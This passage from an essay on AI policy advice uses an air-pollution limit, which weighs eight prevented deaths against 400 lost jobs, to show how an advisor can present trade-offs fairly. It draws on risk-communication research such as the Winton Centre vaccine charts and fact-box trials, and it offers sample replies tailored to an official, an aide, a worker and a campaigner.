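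The labels in the first version also caused trouble. The clots appeared under the heading "Serious harms due to the vaccine", which sounds like a complete list, while the heading for the benefits named only one kind. The copy in the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's evidence, *Weighing up the potential benefits and harms of the Astra-Zeneca COVID-19 vaccine* (2025), has "specific blood clots" instead. At first the team relied on a spoken script to mention the other benefits. That May, it printed the other benefits and harms on the charts, a revision described in the Winton Centre's *Latest data from the MHRA on blood clots* (2021).

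In June 2021, Australian officials published a similar table, *COVID-19 vaccination weighing up the potential benefits against risk of harm* (2021), which also counted hospital admissions and deaths prevented. In it, "low exposure" meant 29 infections per 100,000 people over 16 weeks. The British low rate, sustained for 16 weeks, would be about 2,240 per 100,000, nearly 80 times as high. Someone who saw only the words "low exposure" could not have known about this difference.

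*Infographics on risks associated with COVID-19* (Felgendreff, Siegers and colleagues, 2024) tested versions of the charts in Germany, where many people distrusted the vaccine. In the first of two experiments, each of 824 people saw either no chart, the low-exposure chart or the high-exposure chart. Those who saw a chart rated vaccination as less risky (3.63 against 4.18 on a scale from 1 to 7) but were no more willing to be vaccinated. Which chart they saw made almost no difference, although the benefits were about nine times as large at high exposure. Each person saw only one exposure level, so, like people shown a single dictionary, they had little to judge the numbers against.

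For the air limit, an advisor should put the workers and the residents in separate rows instead of copying this layout. Someone considering a vaccine faces both the clot and the infection, whereas the air limit mostly helps one group and harms another. It is correct to say that, for every million residents, the limit would prevent 4 deaths and put 200 workers out of work, but a reader might take this as a gamble that everyone shares.

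### Gains, losses and the people who bear them

An advisor can word each number both as a gain and as a loss. For people, a good way to do this is to describe both options in full, saying that there will be about eight fewer deaths if the limit passes and about eight more if it does not. Zhang and colleagues found that restating probabilities in a standard form removed most of the effect of wording on models' advice.

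Reversing the outcome works badly when a risk is tiny. The opposite of "eight of 2 million residents would die" is "1,999,992 would not die", which adds no information and makes the deaths look negligible. Reversing the option instead of the outcome avoids this problem.

A table can show both options together. In *Risk communication in tables versus text*, Brick, McDowell and Freeman (2020) gave 2,305 British adults information about antibiotics for ear infections or flu vaccination. Some saw a fact box, a short table of what happens with and without treatment, and others read the same facts as text. Table readers answered 79.6 percent of questions correctly, compared with 69.7 percent for text readers, and the table seemed to help at every level of education. It did not change which treatment people would recommend or how much they trusted the information.

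That is a good result for an advisor, because the aim is to help people understand, not to sway them. But the trial was about personal medical choices, and it tested only the table, not wording numbers both ways. Some readers also thought "out of 100" meant that researchers had studied only 100 people.

Equal detail on both sides is harder to achieve, because a fitter at the plant is a real person, while nobody knows which residents will die. Any resident the advisor profiled would almost certainly not be one of the eight, so the advisor should describe what typically happens to someone in each group and never invent a resident to match the fitter.

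The reply should also name the groups that gain and lose. According to a Winton Centre leaflet for people who advise governments, policy-makers need to see the winners and losers "at a glance". The checklist in *Health Equity Impact Assessment (HEIA) reporting tool* includes the number of people in each affected group and whether the policy helps or harms them. These are specialists' recommendations, not trial results. Neither specifies how finely to divide the population, and an advisor could make the workers hard to find by listing forty groups in a table. Usually the advisor need only name every group whose members would gain or lose a lot, and mention that it can break the figures down further.

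The reply should say whether the law guarantees compensation, a minister has promised it, or the winners could merely afford it. An official who reads "the residents could compensate the workers" may well assume that someone plans to pay them.

### Showing what the verdict depends on

A bare verdict such as "net benefit $16 million" combines several judgements in one number. One summary in Brick and Freeman's (2021) study, *Communicating evidence in icons and summary formats for policymakers*, included the score "Effectiveness: 67%", which actually combined effectiveness, certainty and harms. Brick and Freeman also showed 452 users of British evidence centres and 252 members of the public the icons that the centres use for policies, without labels, and often fewer than half understood them.

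The break-even weight, 1.2 in the air-limit example, at least shows how close the verdict is. It may be no easier to understand than an icon, so the advisor should explain it in a sentence. The main objection is that an official who compares people one at a time has no use for the weight, so it cannot fully explain what the decision depends on.

The advisor should also separate the facts from the values that decide between the options, but the separation is never complete. Freeman's team made a value judgement before drawing anything when it treated a blood clot as comparable to a stay in intensive care. Accurate figures can also change opinions. In an experiment described in a University of Cambridge summary, clearer numbers on a tax's effects raised support for it from 45 to 49 percent. That is fine if the numbers are relevant, but the advisor should explain its choices where different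 ones would change how the trade-off looks.

When an official asks for a recommendation, the AI advisor should give one and state the value judgment behind it. *Informed decisions about public health and social measures* warns that expert advice can mislead people who do not know what it is based on.

Some readers will remember the recommendation and forget the reason for it. Kerr and colleagues did not test a text that combined balanced evidence with an open recommendation, but they suggest that later research should.

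### Three replies to the official

Suppose the official asks, "What should I know before I decide on the air limit?" The first reply starts with a story.

> Ray Dunmore, 51, has been a fitter at the plant for 22 years. He has eleven years left on his mortgage and a disabled son who goes to a day centre nearby. The nearest similar job is an hour and a half away. If the new limit closes the plant, Ray expects to lose about $200,000 before he retires. He is one of 400 workers. Two shops and a bus route depend on the shifts, and the union complains that nobody from the government has explained what the workers should do next. The limit would reduce pollution across the region and prevent an estimated eight deaths over ten years.

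The official learns a good deal about Ray but not whether he is typical. The reply leaves out that 2 million people would be slightly safer and that eight deaths is an uncertain estimate.

The second reply starts with the total.

> Over ten years, the proposed limit has estimated benefits of $96 million and costs of $80 million, for a net benefit of $16 million. At a discount rate of 3 percent, the net benefit falls to about $2 million, and at 7 percent there is a net cost of about $13 million. On the central estimate, the limit passes the cost-benefit test, and the government should adopt it.

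This version looks careful because it discloses an uncertainty, but it mentions neither the deaths nor the jobs. The official would also miss the $12 million value placed on each death and might think the discount rate is the only thing worth arguing about.

The third reply gives both sides in matched form.

> The limit would prevent about eight deaths among the region's 2 million residents over ten years. It would also close a plant and cost each of its 400 workers about $200,000 in lifetime earnings.

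| | If the limit passes | If the present limit stays |
|---|---|---|
| 2 million residents | About 8 fewer deaths over ten years. Each person's risk of dying is 4 in a million lower. | About 8 more deaths over ten years. Each person's risk of dying is 4 in a million higher. |
| 400 workers | Each loses about $200,000, or $80 million in total. A few may also die earlier because they lost their jobs. | Each keeps those earnings. |
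| Compensation | Replacing the workers' earnings would cost $40 per resident. The government has no plan to do so. | Nobody compensates the families of those who die. |

> The job losses are nearly certain, while the figure of eight deaths depends on an estimate of how toxic the pollutant is. If you add up everyone's gains and losses, the question is whether preventing one death matters more than sparing 50 workers a loss of $200,000 each. A standard analysis values each death prevented at $12 million and favours the limit by $16 million. The result would change if you thought a dollar lost by a worker mattered more than $1.20 gained by a resident, or if the closure caused two or more deaths among the workers. If you prefer to compare people one at a time, the workers have the stronger case based on what each person can expect today, but the people who will die have the stronger case based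 on what finally happens. If you would like, I can recommend an option and explain the judgement behind it.

This is the best of the three, but it leaves out non-fatal illness, the likely ages of the people who would die, and what losing the plant would do to the town. The table also has only two options, which was the main weakness of the vaccine charts. The government might be able to delay the limit, help the plant clean up, or write compensation into the law, and any of these that is realistic needs its own column. *SUPPORT Tools for evidence-informed health Policymaking (STP) 13* advises giving the benefits, harms, costs and uncertainty of each option, and notes that many policy-makers are used to seeing three options.

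### Adapting the matched reply

A minister's aide has less time than the official and has to pass the answer on. Brick and Freeman found that users of evidence summaries mainly wanted to know how well a policy works and how good the evidence is. Policy-makers also wanted to know a policy's financial costs and negative consequences. For the aide, the advisor can drop the table and keep what the minister would be embarrassed not to know.

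> The limit would prevent about eight deaths among 2 million residents over ten years. It would also close a plant, costing 400 workers about $200,000 each. The closure is nearly certain, while the number of deaths prevented is an estimate. Compensating the workers would cost $80 million, and the government has no plan to do so. In the cost-benefit analysis, the limit's benefits narrowly exceed its costs, but the analysis leaves out any deaths that the job losses might cause. The minister has to judge whether preventing one death is worth 50 workers losing about $200,000 each, and will probably have to defend that judgement in public.

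This version leaves out the method of comparing people one at a time, because the aide can make little use of it in a short briefing. Leaving it out removes the view that most clearly favours the workers, so the advisor should offer the longer reply as well.

A plant worker who asks what the limit would mean needs a different answer, because the worker isn't making the decision.

> If the limit passes, the plant will probably close and you would lose your job. The average worker there would lose about $200,000 over the rest of their career. Your loss could be larger or smaller, depending on your age, your trade and whether you could move. The government has not promised compensation, so you and your union may want to ask for it before the decision. The government is considering the limit because it would prevent about eight deaths in the region over ten years. Nobody can tell who those people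 would be.

The advisor tells the worker about the deaths as a plain fact and explains the reason for the policy, but does not ask whether 50 jobs are worth a life. A worker may reasonably put their own livelihood first, and the advisor should not invite them to feel guilty about it. If the worker asks whether the policy is fair, the advisor can give the same account it gave the official.

The campaigner asks for a leaflet against the limit and wants only one side.

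> Four hundred people are about to lose their livelihoods so that each of us can be very slightly safer. The new limit would close the plant and cost every worker about $200,000. It would lower each resident's risk of dying over the next ten years by 4 in a million. Replacing the workers' earnings would cost $40 per resident. If that is too much to ask of the people who benefit, how is it fair to ask 400 families to pay $200,000 each? We should tell the government to keep the present limit until it guarantees full compensation.

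The leaflet never mentions the eight deaths, which is acceptable because it openly argues for one side and carries the campaign's name. Separately, the advisor should tell the campaigner that supporters will reply with the total, and that the leaflet must not claim nobody would die.

The campaigner may also want to tell readers that the whole region will pay for the closure. According to research described in *Public contestation over agricultural pollution*, coalitions that think they are losing tend to present the policy they oppose as imposing costs on the wider public and benefiting only a few. The advisor can write this if there are figures for lost taxes or higher prices, but not merely because it would bring more people into the dispute.

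### Lopsided cases, long replies and equal space

Balanced presentation can still show that a case is one-sided, though critics worry that it makes every case look close. If the limit would prevent 800 deaths instead of eight, the 8 in the matched reply's table would become 800, and the question would be whether preventing one death matters more than sparing half a worker's loss. Nearly everyone who adds up gains and losses would find that easy, and the advisor should tell the official so at the start.

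Matched numbers can show that a case is lopsided when matched paragraphs would hide it. *Navigating the Prescription Drug Information System* gives the example of a facts box for the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab. The benefits section says that the two main trials, analysed together, showed no meaningful difference between the drug and a placebo in memory, reasoning or functioning, while the harms section includes brain swelling and bleeding.

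The length of the matched reply is harder to fix. The reply is several times as long as the one that starts with the total, and Brick and Freeman point out that officials rarely read long technical documents, such as a 67-page report on airport runways. A table helps somewhat, since readers in the fact-box trial found it more engaging than text. The advisor can also put both harms in the opening sentences, so that an official who reads no further still learns about the 400 workers and the eight deaths.

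A chatbot can answer follow-up questions, so a short version can leave out details the official can easily request, such as the discount rate. The short version should keep whatever the official would not think to ask about, such as the possible deaths among the workers.

The hardest objection to the matched table is that giving both groups equal space is itself a moral choice. The workers and the residents get about the same space, although there are 5,000 times as many residents. This treats them like the two sides in a court case, which is a familiar idea of fairness. Someone who adds up losses might instead want space to be proportional to the total harm on each side. Someone who compares individuals might give the most space to whoever stands to lose the most, and would then have to decide whether that is a worker or a resident who dies.

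Any layout can favor one side, but the choice of layout matters less if the advisor answers the same questions about each group. These are how many people the decision affects, what happens to a typical person, how likely that is, and whether anyone will make up the loss. The answers need not be the same length. An official who thinks the advisor has given one side too much space can still find the same kinds of facts about the other.
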